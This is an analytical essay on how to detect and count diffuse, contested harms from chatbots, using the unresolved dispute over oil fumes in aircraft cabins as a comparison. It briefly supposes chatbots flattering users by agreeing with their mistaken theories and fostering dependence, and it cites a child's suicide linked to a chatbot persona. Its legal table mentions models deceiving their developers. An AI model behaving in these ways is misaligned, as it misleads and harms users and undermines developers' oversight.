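# Detecting diffuse, contested harms from deployed AI when causation is disputed

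## What makes a harm diffuse and contested

A diffuse harm is spread over many people and is usually small for each, so no single event shows its size. Causation is contested when informed parties disagree about whether the suspected product causes the harm at all, or whether it did in a given case. Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise both difficulties. People suspect that these systems deepen loneliness, encourage false beliefs and weaken learning. For most users who might be affected, there is no accident to investigate and no agreed way to tell what the system contributed.

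Diffuse harms are harder to trace than a plane crash, which is plainly visible, has identifiable victims, and leaves wreckage and flight recorders that let investigators work back to a cause. A data breach is less visible, but once someone finds it, there is a list of exposed accounts and a flaw in the software. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited*, an April 2026 opinion essay on engineers' responsibilities, contrasts such failures with the harms from leaded petrol and cigarettes. Leaded petrol lowered the intelligence of a generation of children, although no single tank of fuel did measurable damage, and no one can match a particular cigarette to a particular cancer. The essay puts social media and AI in the same category, but its examples don't fully support doing so. The harms from lead and tobacco are diffuse, but science has settled their causes, and a list of products that turned out to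 be harmful leaves out the ones that people wrongly suspected.

The long argument over oil fumes in aircraft cabins is a better comparison for AI, because it is still unsettled.

### How oil gets into cabin air

An airliner at cruising height flies through air too thin to breathe, so it has to pump compressed air into the cabin. On nearly all modern jets, that air comes from the engines. Spinning blades in the engine's compressor squeeze outside air before any fuel burns, and valves draw some of it off. Coolers and air-conditioning units cool this "bleed air" before it flows into the cabin, where it mixes with a roughly equal amount of recirculated air. The auxiliary power unit (APU), a smaller engine that runs mainly on the ground, can also supply bleed air. Most US airliners filter the recirculated air, according to *Cabin Air Quality*, a page by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).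 The bleed air goes in unfiltered. Only the Boeing 787 uses electric compressors instead of bleed air to supply the cabin.

The engine's shafts turn on bearings that need a constant supply of oil. Michaelis (2022), in *Aircraft contaminated air*, explains that pressurised air from the compressor pushes inward across the seals of the bearing chamber and holds the oil back. The seals restrict the flow but don't stop it completely. When engine power changes, or the crew switches from one air supply to another, the pressure across a seal can shift and let a little oil through. If the oil crosses upstream of the point where the bleed air leaves the compressor, some can reach the cabin. Larger amounts get through when a seal or bearing fails, or when a mechanic overfills the oil. Hydraulic fluid can take a similar route if a line ruptures and the engine or APU sucks in the spray. Contamination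 of the air supply by any of these fluids is called a fume event.

How often the small leaks happen is also disputed. According to Michaelis, a former airline pilot who argues that the fumes cause illness, engine makers hold that no oil crosses the seals of a normally running engine, that any lost oil leaves through a vent and a drain, and that certification confirms this. Michaelis replies that certification relies on steady running, whereas the frequent small leaks happen when engine power changes. *Cabin Fumes* (2023), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also treats small leaks as routine, while the FAA writes of rare mechanical failures.

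The two accounts imply different exposures. If oil leaks only when equipment fails, most crew members will seldom or never breathe its fumes. If seals also leak a little oil during ordinary climbs and descents, every crew member has a low exposure throughout their career, and no incident form will record it.

### What crews notice, and what remains in dispute

The first sign of oil or hydraulic fluid fumes in an aircraft cabin is usually a smell. The acids in heated engine oil smell of dirty socks, and hydraulic fluid smells acrid. Visible smoke or haze is much rarer. But smell is an unreliable guide. IFALPA warns that two people may describe the same fumes differently and that the sense of smell tires quickly. Galley equipment, lavatories, de-icing fluid and electrical faults also produce odours. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Cabin air quality* page, confirmed bleed-air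 incidents make up only 5% of the fume reports the authority receives each year.

Both sides accept that some people feel ill at the time. IATA's *Cabin Air Quality Event*, a 2018 information sheet from the airlines' trade association, lists irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, shortness of breath, headache, nausea, abdominal discomfort and tiredness, which usually pass within hours or days. Pilots also worry about being impaired while flying. After strong fumes on an approach to Heathrow in September 2019, a co-pilot became incapacitated once the aircraft had stopped on a taxiway. Neither the operator nor Britain's accident investigators, the AAIB, could find the source of the fumes.

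The dispute is about the neurological, respiratory and heart problems that some crew members report long after a fume event. In 2000, researchers who blamed the air supply named this aerotoxic syndrome, which is still not an established medical diagnosis. *Health consequences of exposure to aircraft contaminated air and fume events* (Burdon, Budnik et al., 2023) argues that the link is real. (Michaelis is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent.) Part of its evidence is that crew members often need medical attention after a fume event, while few passengers suffer more than irritation. It suggests that years of low exposure make crews more vulnerable. That may be true, but crews also have reasons to see a doctor that passengers lack. IFALPA, for example, recommends that any crew member who felt unwell stop flying until a doctor has passed them fit.

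On the other side, the UK Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on Aircraft Cabin Air Quality* (2024) concluded that the chemical concentrations reported in cabin air are unlikely to make crews ill, whether exposure is short or long. Almost all those concentrations were measured on ordinary flights. The committee found very few measurements from fume events, a gap Burdon and colleagues also criticize. In 2013 the same committee judged that the immediate illness might be poisoning or a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm causes real symptoms, and noted that it can be disabling either way. The CAA considers lasting illness from toxic cabin air unlikely but does not rule it out. IATA maintains that research has established no causal link. The question is still under review, and the committee behind the US National Academies' *Overall Aircraft Cabin Air Quality* scheduled a session with medical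 professionals for August 2026.

Investigators can trace the probable source of a fume event without being able to explain the symptoms reported after it. On 24 April 2024, two pilots flew an Airbus A320 without passengers from Madrid to Dublin. According to the *Final Report* (2025) from the AAIU, Ireland's air accident investigators, the commander noticed a slight chemical smell after take-off. The rest of this account comes from AeroInside's *Lingus A320 at Madrid and Dublin on Apr 24th 2024*, an incident page that reproduces the investigators' analysis. The first officer smelled nothing at that stage, but during the descent, at about 6,500 feet, both pilots noticed a very strong odour and put on oxygen masks. After landing, a hospital gave them blood tests, X-rays and heart traces, found nothing abnormal and sent them home, but they continued to report symptoms for a time. The investigators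 traced the probable source of the fumes to oil that had leaked on the outside of the auxiliary power unit and been drawn into its compressor, but they could not attribute the symptoms to any specific cause.

### Chatbots: the common effects and the grave ones

The suspected everyday effects of chatbots are easy to overlook because nothing obvious prompts an investigation. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may see friends a little less. A chatbot may agree with someone's mistaken theory when a friend would have objected. Some people may come to depend on it for decisions they used to make alone, and a student may hand in a better essay but learn less from writing it. Each of these effects could also have another cause, since lonely people look for company and students took shortcuts long before AI. Many of the people affected would not think they had been harmed, so they would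 not report it.

The cases that fill the news differ from these mild effects. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, including the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had spent months talking with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. They observe that such an exchange can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. The same applies to mild effects, but the collection provides little evidence about those because it includes only discrete episodes that became public through a lawsuit, a regulator's action, press coverage or something similar. A child becoming slightly lonelier over a year would not qualify. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that public reporting is selective, and they claim only that certain harms and failures appear together, not that one caused the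 other. They also don't compare the 1,331 incidents with the number of children using AI, so the total doesn't show how likely a child is to be harmed.

The grave cases may be the most visible part of the same problem as the mild ones, but the two could also have different causes and affect different people. Researchers cannot infer from a death how many users are a little lonelier. Even if a study found that chatbots made users slightly lonelier on average, that would not show that a chatbot caused any particular death.

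### Why scale hides a harm

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and each week makes 1 in 100,000 of them ill enough to need a doctor. That is 12,000 people a week, but almost no user would see a pattern. If someone had 200 acquaintances who all used the chatbot, there would be about a 1 in 500 chance in any week that one of them was affected. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see about one case a year and have no particular reason to connect it with a chatbot.

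The figures in this example have names. *Exposure* is the amount of contact with the suspected cause, here 1.2 billion users in a week; for cabin air it might be flights or hours flown. The *harm rate* is harmful events divided by exposure, here 1 per 100,000 users per week. The *reporting probability* is the chance that a harmful event, once it has happened, enters the record. Multiplied together, they give the number of genuine reports to expect:

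expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

If the company receives 120 reports a week, it cannot tell from the count alone whether the chatbot harmed 12,000 people and 1 in 100 reported it, or harmed 1,200 and 1 in 10 reported it. Aviation has the same problem. The FAA cites a 2015 review that put cabin air events below 33 per million departures, but that rate covers only known events, so it is little help in estimating how many people became ill.

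Coincidental illness makes the reports even harder to interpret. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users develop the same illness each week for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. That adds 1.2 million cases to the 12,000 the chatbot causes. If just 1 in 10,000 of the people with unrelated cases wrongly report the chatbot as the cause, they add 120 reports, and half of all reports are then mistaken.

So even many reports can at most be a *signal*, a pattern in the data that justifies investigation but does not establish a cause. There was such a signal for the A320 that flew to Dublin. Crews had reported odours on that aircraft in the preceding weeks, mechanics replaced its APU on 28 March, and a fortnight later another crew reported a strong smell of socks. The repeated reports suggested a fault in that aircraft. Mechanics replaced the second APU only after more searching and another fume event.

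*General causation* means that a product can cause a harm, and *specific causation* means that it caused the harm in a particular person. The hypothetical case assumes that the chatbot can cause the illness. Yet of the 1,212,000 people who fall ill in a week, only about 1 in 100 do so because of the chatbot, and their symptoms may not distinguish them from the rest. A patient picked at random who blamed the chatbot would probably be wrong, so a company could win nearly every individual lawsuit while its product made 12,000 people ill each week. The Committee on Toxicity considered only general causation. It asked whether chemicals identified in cabin air could cause illness, not what had made any particular crew member ill.

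### Where the comparison fails

Instruments can measure exposure to oil in air. In tests in 2022 the FAA had known quantities of engine oil, hydraulic fluid and de-icing fluid injected into a test engine, and in 2023 its staff contaminated the bleed air of a Boeing 747. Sensors and chemical samples recorded the results. Burdon and colleagues point out that airliners in service carry no such sensors, so the exposure is seldom measured. A chatbot company can store every word of a conversation, but nobody has a unit for measuring the user's exposure. The same reply may console one reader and upset another, and users partly determine their own exposure, since each answer depends on what they typed.

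Users choose how much they use a chatbot. By contrast, an airline largely decides how many hours a pilot flies, and feeling ill does not lead a pilot to fly more. Loneliness may well lead a person to use a chatbot, so heavy use and loneliness would go together even if the chatbot had no effect or did some good.

The nocebo question also has a different meaning for chatbots. In a cabin, it matters whether a chemical or an expectation made someone ill, because removing the chemical solves only the first problem. A chatbot can affect people only through what they read and come to believe, so showing that an injury was psychological would not rule out the chatbot as its cause.

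A chatbot may comfort or teach some of its users while it harms others, and reducing its use would deprive the first group of that benefit. Cleaner air, by contrast, takes nothing away from the people on board, because nobody gains anything from breathing engine oil. Even a perfect count of a chatbot's harms would leave out its benefits.

Finally, chatbots change much faster than airliners. Aircraft engines have supplied cabin air in much the same way for decades, so reports made twenty years apart can still describe the same hazard. Chatbots change every few months, so a study that follows users for a year may cover several different products under one name, and the version participants used may no longer exist by the time the results appear.

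## Deciding what counts as an incident

A monitoring system needs a *case definition*, a written rule for which events to count. Events that don't meet it are not recorded, so nobody can later look for a pattern among them.

US airlines have to report fume events to the FAA, but the term has no exact definition, according to *Airplane Cabin Fumes*, an article by the US law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The article uses the term for smoke, vapour or noxious gas that contaminates the cockpit or cabin, which could include smoke from an overheated oven as well as fumes from oil or hydraulic fluid. If a stricter rule counted only fumes from certain sources, flight attendants usually wouldn't know whether to report an event, because they usually can't tell oil from an oven or de-icing fluid by smell.

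The choice of rule can change the count twentyfold. According to the UK regulator, confirmed bleed-air incidents make up 5% of fume reports, so 1,000 reports contain 1,000 events if every report counts, or 50 if only confirmed ones do. Neither is the true number of leaks, because the larger figure includes fumes from ovens and the smaller one leaves out any leak whose source nobody found. The FAA's 2015 review put the frequency of contamination at between 2.7 and 33 events per million departures, a twelvefold range. Different counting rules could explain some of that range, as could differences between aircraft or in how readily crews report.

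US regulations also require cabin air to be free of harmful or hazardous concentrations of fumes. That standard would make a poor case definition, because the two sides disagree about which concentrations are harmful. An airline that thought low concentrations were harmless would record nothing, and the lack of records would then seem to support its view. In September 2025 members of Congress urged the FAA to speed up work on a standardised system for airline employees to report smoke and fumes. A standard form would make reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide what should be reported on it.

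### Five definitions of an AI incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reported harm from AI, takes aviation as its model. The AIID's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, or an accident if it burns them. Under this scheme, fumes that might incapacitate a pilot are an incident regardless of their effect on anyone's long-term health. A flight attendant's slow decline in health over twenty years would be neither an incident nor an accident, because it never endangers a flight.

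The AIID's own definition is wider and includes near harm if something outside the system prevented the damage (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). An event counts if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't need proof, because they record allegations and word them as such.

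The other four definitions come from governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote one as a common benchmark. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each define a narrower class of events that companies must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of all five. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the EU's reporting rule.

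| Definition | Harm it covers | Link to the AI | Who reports, and when | Where reports go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience | The AI played an important part | Anyone may; no deadline | A public database |
| OECD | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment; no minimum severity | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | The definition itself creates no duty | The OECD's public monitor, which draws on news reports |
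| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Providers of high-risk systems, within 15 days; 10 after a death, 2 for infrastructure | National authorities or the EU's AI Office; Article 73 does not require publication |
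| SB 53 (RAISE adopts the same definition) | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that raises such a risk | "Results in" or "causing" | In California, developers of the most advanced models, within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In California, the Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency |

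Small differences in wording can determine whether a definition covers diffuse harm. The OECD definition covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event, and harm to "groups of people" as well as to one person, so it doesn't require a particular moment or victim. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which on its face excludes anything gradual.

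Article 73 sets a lower bar for causation than for severity. A "reasonable likelihood" of a link between the system and the harm is enough to trigger a company's duty to report, and after a death a suspicion is enough. But the harm must be grave, and the company makes the first judgement about its own product.

### When the European duty takes effect

Of the three laws, only the AI Act has a health clause that could cover an ordinary illness. The Act's Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows did not move. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules that classify and govern those systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for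 AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 73 therefore seems to bind few or no companies until December 2027, although the regulation doesn't state this explicitly.

Even after that, most high-risk systems already on the market will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Products that change every few months may not stay exempt for long.

The European Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It released a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). Wallace and Burnett consulted the Commission's page on 29 June 2026 and still cited the draft in *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an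 Ethics Problem*. It is unclear whether a final version has followed.

The guidance matters because the Act doesn't spell out what counts as "serious harm" to health. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the draft refers to life-threatening illness, impairment and hospitalisation. Scale matters for breaches of fundamental rights, which companies would have to report only if they were both significant and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A widespread but mild breach would therefore not have to be reported.

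### A chatbot that makes its users slightly more dependent

Suppose a company updates its chatbot to sound warmer. Six months later, a survey finds that users consult it a little more often before making decisions and feel a little less able to decide alone. Nobody has gone to hospital, and hardly anyone has complained.

The AIID accepts psychological harm, and the update has a date, but the database's editors also need to know what happened and to whom. Atherton and McGregor classify studies that report a pattern without identifiable cases as "issues", a separate category for hazards not yet tied to a specific event. The survey would probably count as an issue. A documented case of one user's dependence could still become an incident, as could a lawsuit describing traceable harm to a group of users.

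The OECD definition fits better because the update could be a circumstance that indirectly harmed the health of a group, and the definition sets no minimum severity. It is still unclear whether slight dependence counts as harm to health. People depend on maps and calculators without anyone calling them ill, so a usable case definition would need some sign of damage, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or an inability to make ordinary decisions without it.

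The company would have nothing to report under Article 73, because an ordinary chatbot may not be a high-risk system and slight dependence is not serious harm. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. This class is more likely to include the models behind leading chatbots. According to TNW's technology news story *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows fifteen days to report serious harm to health. But TNW finds no obvious deadline for reporting model behavior that nobody intended but that has no concrete consequence. The code would be even harder to apply to the warmer chatbot, because its designers may have intended the warmth.

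SB 53 and RAISE don't cover the update either. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, no catastrophe followed, and the model did not deceive its developer.

So one definition out of five might count the update, and no law would require the company to report it. If the effect were real and reached 100 million people, the official reports would look the same as if it had never happened, so a lack of mandatory reports is no evidence that mild harm is absent. This gap is not necessarily a fault in the laws, because SB 53 and RAISE are meant for catastrophes, and a law that punishes companies for failing to report has to specify fairly clearly what they must report.

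### One incident or a million

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

In aviation, a flight gives an event a natural boundary. If fumes make six crew members ill on one flight, there is one fume event and six ill people. Repeated failures are harder to count. Crews reported odours several times on the A320 that later flew to Dublin, and an analyst could count each report as a separate event or all of them as one long-running problem with the aircraft.

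Unlike a flight, chatbot use has no clear start and end that would define a single incident. Suppose one update harms a million people and an unrelated bug harms ten. Counting causes gives two incidents that appear equally important. Counting people gives 1,000,010 cases, only ten of them from the bug. Counting harmful conversations gives a total that depends heavily on how often a few frequent users log on.

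The AIID mostly counts events. Later articles or lawsuits about the same event go into the existing record. A new event involving the same system, with similar causes and harm, is a "variant". A coordinated campaign can be a single incident, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every post or target. These rules suit an archive that people search for examples of AI failures, but they also mean that the number of records cannot measure the amount of harm.

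Engineers fixing the warmer chatbot need one entry for the behaviour, since one change might correct it everywhere. Researchers measuring its harm rate need the number of people harmed. A record could serve both groups if it described the behaviour once and gave its dates, the software version, the number of people exposed and an estimate of how many it harmed. For the warmer chatbot, the entry might show one behaviour, 100 million people exposed and an unknown number harmed. Publishing that entry would be uncomfortable, but readers would learn more from it than from "one incident" or "no incidents".

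The unit of counting also determines whether small harms can add up to a serious one. The AI Act's health clause refers to the death of "a person" or serious harm to "a person's health", so a million slight harms would not seem to meet it. An earlier version of RAISE added up harm across people, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. But it had no way to add up mild psychological harm, and the current definitions in the three laws don't have one either.

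Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm. They are right about service outages, the case they have in mind, because thousands of people who briefly can't reach a chatbot have usually suffered only inconvenience. The warning is less convincing when many people each lose something small but lasting.

### Broad rules and narrow ones

A broad case definition lets in reports of burnt meals and bad moods, which someone then has to sort through. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside AI companies, where staff must check large numbers of automated alerts, many of which may be false. A large total can also frighten people who don't know how broad the definition is. If some of the illness attributed to "fume events" in aircraft cabins is a nocebo effect, publicity about thousands of these events might make more people ill.

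Narrow definitions avoid that alarm, but their failures are harder to notice. If airlines recorded fumes only when mechanics found leaking oil, their records could never show whether leaks too small for mechanics to find make people ill. Similarly, a rule that counts chatbot harm only when someone goes to hospital would miss mild cases, however many there were.

Analysts can narrow a broad record later by setting aside doubtful entries, but they can't recover events that nobody wrote down. This favours recording broadly while reserving legal deadlines for grave events. Wallace and Burnett distinguish organisations that record only harms from those that also record hazards and near misses. Burnett runs a company that sells incident-management software, so he has an interest in longer records, but the distinction is still useful.

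A broader rule still wouldn't cover the warmer chatbot, because no user experienced an event to report. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms and must then rely entirely on reports from the people affected. But the company could ask a sample of users structured questions before and after an update to look for a change across the whole group, without waiting for complaints.

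Definitions also have to remain useful as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". The AIID keeps adding to its rules for accepting reports, so a change in its yearly total may partly reflect a change in the rules. Analysts can correct for this only if each record shows which version of the rules its editor applied.

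### Recording an event without asserting its cause

Epidemiologists often grade cases instead of using a single cut-off. During an outbreak, a person with typical symptoms may be classed as a suspected case, one who also had contact with a known patient as a probable case, and one with a positive laboratory test as a confirmed case. All three enter the record, and the grade shows how strong the evidence is for each.

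Airlines could grade fume events in the same way. One crew member's report of an unexplained smell might be enough for a suspected event. A probable event might also need a fault that could explain the smell, and a confirmed event might need a chemical sample showing oil in the air supply. These grades would apply only to the fumes. Any illness would need its own grade, and so would its link to the fumes. Investigators traced the fumes on the flight to Dublin to a probable source, so the flight would be recorded as a probable fume event, with reported symptoms and a suspected link between the two. Investigators could record all of this without taking a side on aerotoxic syndrome.

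Some AI records already include parts of such a scheme. Sidhu and colleagues report that one classification hosted by the AIID marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Wallace and Burnett propose recording whether an AI system caused a harm, contributed to it, amplified it, failed to prevent it or was merely present. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later. For general-purpose models, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers would have good reason to delay reporting until the cause was certain, which may never happen in a contested case.

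The grades are harder to define for a chatbot. A user who says they can no longer make decisions alone could be a suspected case of dependence. If their conversations show growing reliance after the update, and a questionnaire shows the same change, the case might become probable. But dependence has no equivalent of the chemical sample. Even if examining one user confirms that they are dependent, it can't show that they would have been less dependent without the update.

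If "confirmed" required proof of the cause, the count of confirmed cases might stay at zero for years, and a company could present that zero as evidence of safety. The same can happen with fume events, since airliners in service carry no sensors to confirm them. A published count should therefore state what evidence each grade requires and how many cases investigators have examined. Five confirmed cases among 100 reports would be reassuring if investigators had examined all 100, but not if they had examined only ten.

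## Why most events are never reported

A case definition applies only to events that somebody reports, and an event can be lost at five points. People may not notice the harm. They may notice it but not connect it to the product, or connect the two but think the harm too trivial to mention. They may decide that reporting would be too burdensome. Or they may file a report where nobody counts it together with other reports.

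Moderate losses at each step between a harm and its official count leave very few harms counted. Suppose a product harms 1,000 people and half of them notice (500). Half of those blame the product (250), two in five of those think the harm is worth mentioning (100), and two in five of those report it (40). If half the reports reach somebody who counts them, the official total is 20, or 2% of the people harmed, although no step lost more than 60%.

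The total can also change while the harm stays the same. If a campaign persuaded all 100 people who thought the harm worth mentioning to report it, the count would rise from 20 to 50.

### Where fume events drop out

People usually notice a fume event by its smell, but on the flight from Madrid to Dublin the first officer at first smelled nothing, although the commander did. Harm from a chatbot may have no noticeable sign. For example, a student who uses one can't compare what they learned with what they would have learned without it.

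Crews can connect an illness with fumes more easily than passengers can. For *Toxic Fumes Are Leaking Into Airplanes, Sickening Crews and Passengers*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Katz, West and Tangel (2025) interviewed two doctors who had each treated more than 100 crew members after fume events, but only one passenger. Fumes may rarely hurt passengers, who fly less. But a passenger with a headache the day after a flight could also blame many other things, while crew members hear about fumes from one another. According to a Journal explainer republished by To Vima, crews also have ways to report exposure and passengers don't. One of the doctors calls the number of affected passengers an "open question".

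Whether crew members report a smell depends partly on what they expect to happen next. According to Katz and colleagues, Airbus used to require an inspection and a deep clean after a typical fume event. Airlines complained that this kept aircraft out of service, and Airbus relaxed the rule so that an airline did not have to act immediately if the smell was weak and had not occurred in the previous ten days. An internal document described such odours as a "minor comfort issue". That may be a fair description of most of them, but a crew member who expects no inspection has less reason to write a report, and without an inspection nobody finds the source.

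Other events are recorded but never reported. The US reporting rule covers a failure, malfunction or defect that causes fumes during flight. Read narrowly, it excludes smells at the gate and smells for which mechanics find no defect. Fumes often appear as the engines slow for descent, and mechanics can't easily recreate those conditions on the ground.

Even the reports that were filed went uncounted for years. For its 2020 investigation, the Los Angeles Times used a database of voluntary safety reports run by NASA. NASA did not mark which reports involved fume events, so the reporters started from more than 900 incidents involving smoke, fumes or illness, according to AviationPros' *Los Angeles Times Investigated Toxic Chemicals on Airplanes* (2020). The Journal instead used the FAA's mandatory reports. Its reporters had to write software that gathered 15 years of records one day at a time,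 according to the Online News Association's *Toxic Fumes Are Leaking Into Airplanes*, an entry for a journalism award.

### Rates from 12 to 800 per million

Published estimates of how often fume events happen on US flights differ by a factor of more than 60. The lowest come from the FAA's files. The FAA still cites its 2015 review, which put the rate below 33 per million departures. Its medical institute later searched the same kind of airline reports for 2016 to 2019 and found a rate of 17.5 to 30.4 per million for events it could trace to heated oil, hydraulic fluid or fuel (DeJohn, Alves and colleagues, 2023, *Smoke, Odors, and Fumes Events in US Airliners*).

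*Characterization of the frequency and nature of bleed air contamination events*, an FAA-funded study by researchers at Kansas State University, used a broader definition that covers smoke, oil odours, fumes and any symptom that might be related to them. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported the university's estimate of one event per 5,000 flights, or 200 per million.

The Journal's reporters trained a statistical model on reports that experts had classified, used it to pick out likely fume events, and checked the results with a large language model. They found about 12 events per million departures in 2014 and nearly 108 in 2024. They also obtained an airline's internal document in which IATA put the US rate at 800 per million.

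| Source | What it counts | Flights covered | Events per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2015 review | "Cabin air quality events" | Aircraft departures | Below 33 |
| Kansas State, 2015 | Smoke, oil odours, fumes and possibly related symptoms | US carriers, 2007–2012 | About 200 |
| DeJohn and colleagues | FAA reports linked definitely or possibly to oil, hydraulic fluid or fuel | US airlines, 2016–2019 | 17.5 to 30.4 |
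| Katz and colleagues | FAA reports classified by odour and maintenance findings | Largest US airlines, 2014 and 2024 | 12, rising to 108 |
| IATA, as reported by Katz and colleagues | Events in internal airline data; published accounts give no definition | US departures; published accounts give no period | 800 |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. DeJohn and colleagues began with 6,656 reports of smoke, odours or fumes. Only 660 definitely met their narrower definition, and another 487 possibly did. Their rates imply about 37.7 million departures, so counting all 6,656 reports would have given roughly 177 per million departures, which is ten times their lower estimate and close to the Kansas State figure.

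The years also differ, because the review was published in 2015 and doesn't cover 2024. At 33 per million, US airlines would have had about 330 fume events in 2024, but Katz and colleagues found more than twice that many reports in the FAA's files for the 15 biggest airlines alone.

IATA's figure is the hardest to dismiss as campaigning, because airlines have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in their own documents. If IATA and the Journal counted the same kind of event, about one in seven reached the FAA in a form that the Journal's reporters could recognise. But IATA may have included smells from ovens or toilets. If only 5% of its events were confirmed bleed-air incidents, as in Britain, its rate would fall from 800 to 40 per million, not far above the FAA's ceiling. So the true rate isn't necessarily near the middle of the range.

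### The FAA's reply

The FAA told the Journal that the increase "reflects a healthy safety culture" and was partly due to a change in its reporting guidance. In that guidance, *Voluntary Reporting of Fume or Smoke Events Onboard Passenger-Carrying Aircraft*, dated 12 November 2024, the FAA asks airlines to describe the smell and its intensity, the location, the source if known, the phase of flight, the duration and any medical attention on board. The guidance is not legally binding, but the reports it covers were already mandatory, despite the word "Voluntary" in its title.

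The timing of the new guidance limits how much of the increase it can explain, because only the last 50 days of 2024 came after the change. If the rate had stayed at 12 per million until then and flights were spread evenly over the year, the rate would have had to jump to about 715 in those 50 days, a sixtyfold increase, to bring the year's average to 108. The Journal also found that the rise began in 2016. In the Office of Rep. Pappas' *Letter to FAA on toxic fume events* (2025), members of Congress similarly wrote that the new guidance might account for part of the latest increase, but that reports had been rising for a decade.

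The guidance could still have had some effect in those weeks, even if it prompted no extra reports, because a report that mentions a smell of dirty socks is easier to classify as a fume event than one that mentions only an odour. The guidance will matter more in comparisons between 2024 and later years, because a better form can increase the number of recorded fume events even if the air has not got worse.

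Growing awareness among crews more plausibly explains a rise that lasted years, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it could have affected reporting. They attribute much of the increase to leaks on one family of aircraft. Leaks and crews' willingness to report them could both have increased.

### What a report can cost

A pilot who reports feeling ill may not be allowed to fly again. In 2017 Andrew Myers, a pilot for the US airline JetBlue, collapsed after helping mechanics test an aircraft with repeated fume problems. According to Katz and colleagues, his doctors diagnosed a nervous system injury and an FAA-authorised examiner refused to renew his medical certificate. Examiners should refuse to certify pilots who can't fly safely, but this gives pilots with milder symptoms a reason not to report them. Myers's wife, also a trained pilot, told the Journal that she knew of pilots who had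 gone back to work when they should not have.

Employers can make reporting riskier for workers. Florentina Tudor, a senior cabin crew member at the European airline Wizz Air, had flagged about ten incidents in less than a year when the airline suspended her in 2023 and asked her to see a company-appointed psychologist. She refused and was examined at Romania's aviation medical institute, which found her fit to fly. The airline dismissed her after she refused again. In June 2025 a judge called the airline's response too harsh and reversed the dismissal, but cut her pay by 10% for three months. Her union appealed. Wizz told the Journal that it had followed the relevant rules and investigates all crew reports properly.

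In a case that is still undecided, former Aer Lingus captain Tom O'Riordan says that oil fumes poisoned him on 5 June 2023 while he was flying an empty Airbus A320 from London to Dublin, and that he suffered brain damage. He had twice reported odours or fumes on the aircraft the day before (Corry, 2026, *Aer Lingus pilot describes ‘feeling like criminal’ during WRC hearing*). An air safety report recorded that both pilots noticed a smell on the approach and put on oxygen masks (RTÉ, *Gardai called over Aer Lingus pilot hunger strike threat*). O'Riordan went to hospital and never returned to work as a pilot.

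Aer Lingus dismissed O'Riordan in August 2024. It says his social media posts were serious gross misconduct and that he set out to damage colleagues. He says the airline punished him as a whistleblower, and he has taken it to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, a tribunal for employment disputes. Besides filing reports, he announced a hunger strike at a grievance meeting in February 2024 and refused to leave the airline's headquarters. An Aer Lingus witness told the tribunal that he had demanded payments of more than €3 million as well as disclosures to staff about fumes. O'Riordan testified that he believed the public and crews were in danger and that the airline knew about the fumes and was doing nothing.

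Part of the dispute is over where the dismissed pilot published his evidence. The tribunal heard that he had posted a repair report on an engine from the aircraft, and that Aer Lingus regarded the report as confidential (The Irish Times, *Top Aer Lingus executive denies pilot’s dismissal was ‘to silence him’*, 2026). The airline's barrister argues that whistleblower law does not protect the posts. Aer Lingus also denies that it put any passengers or crew at risk.

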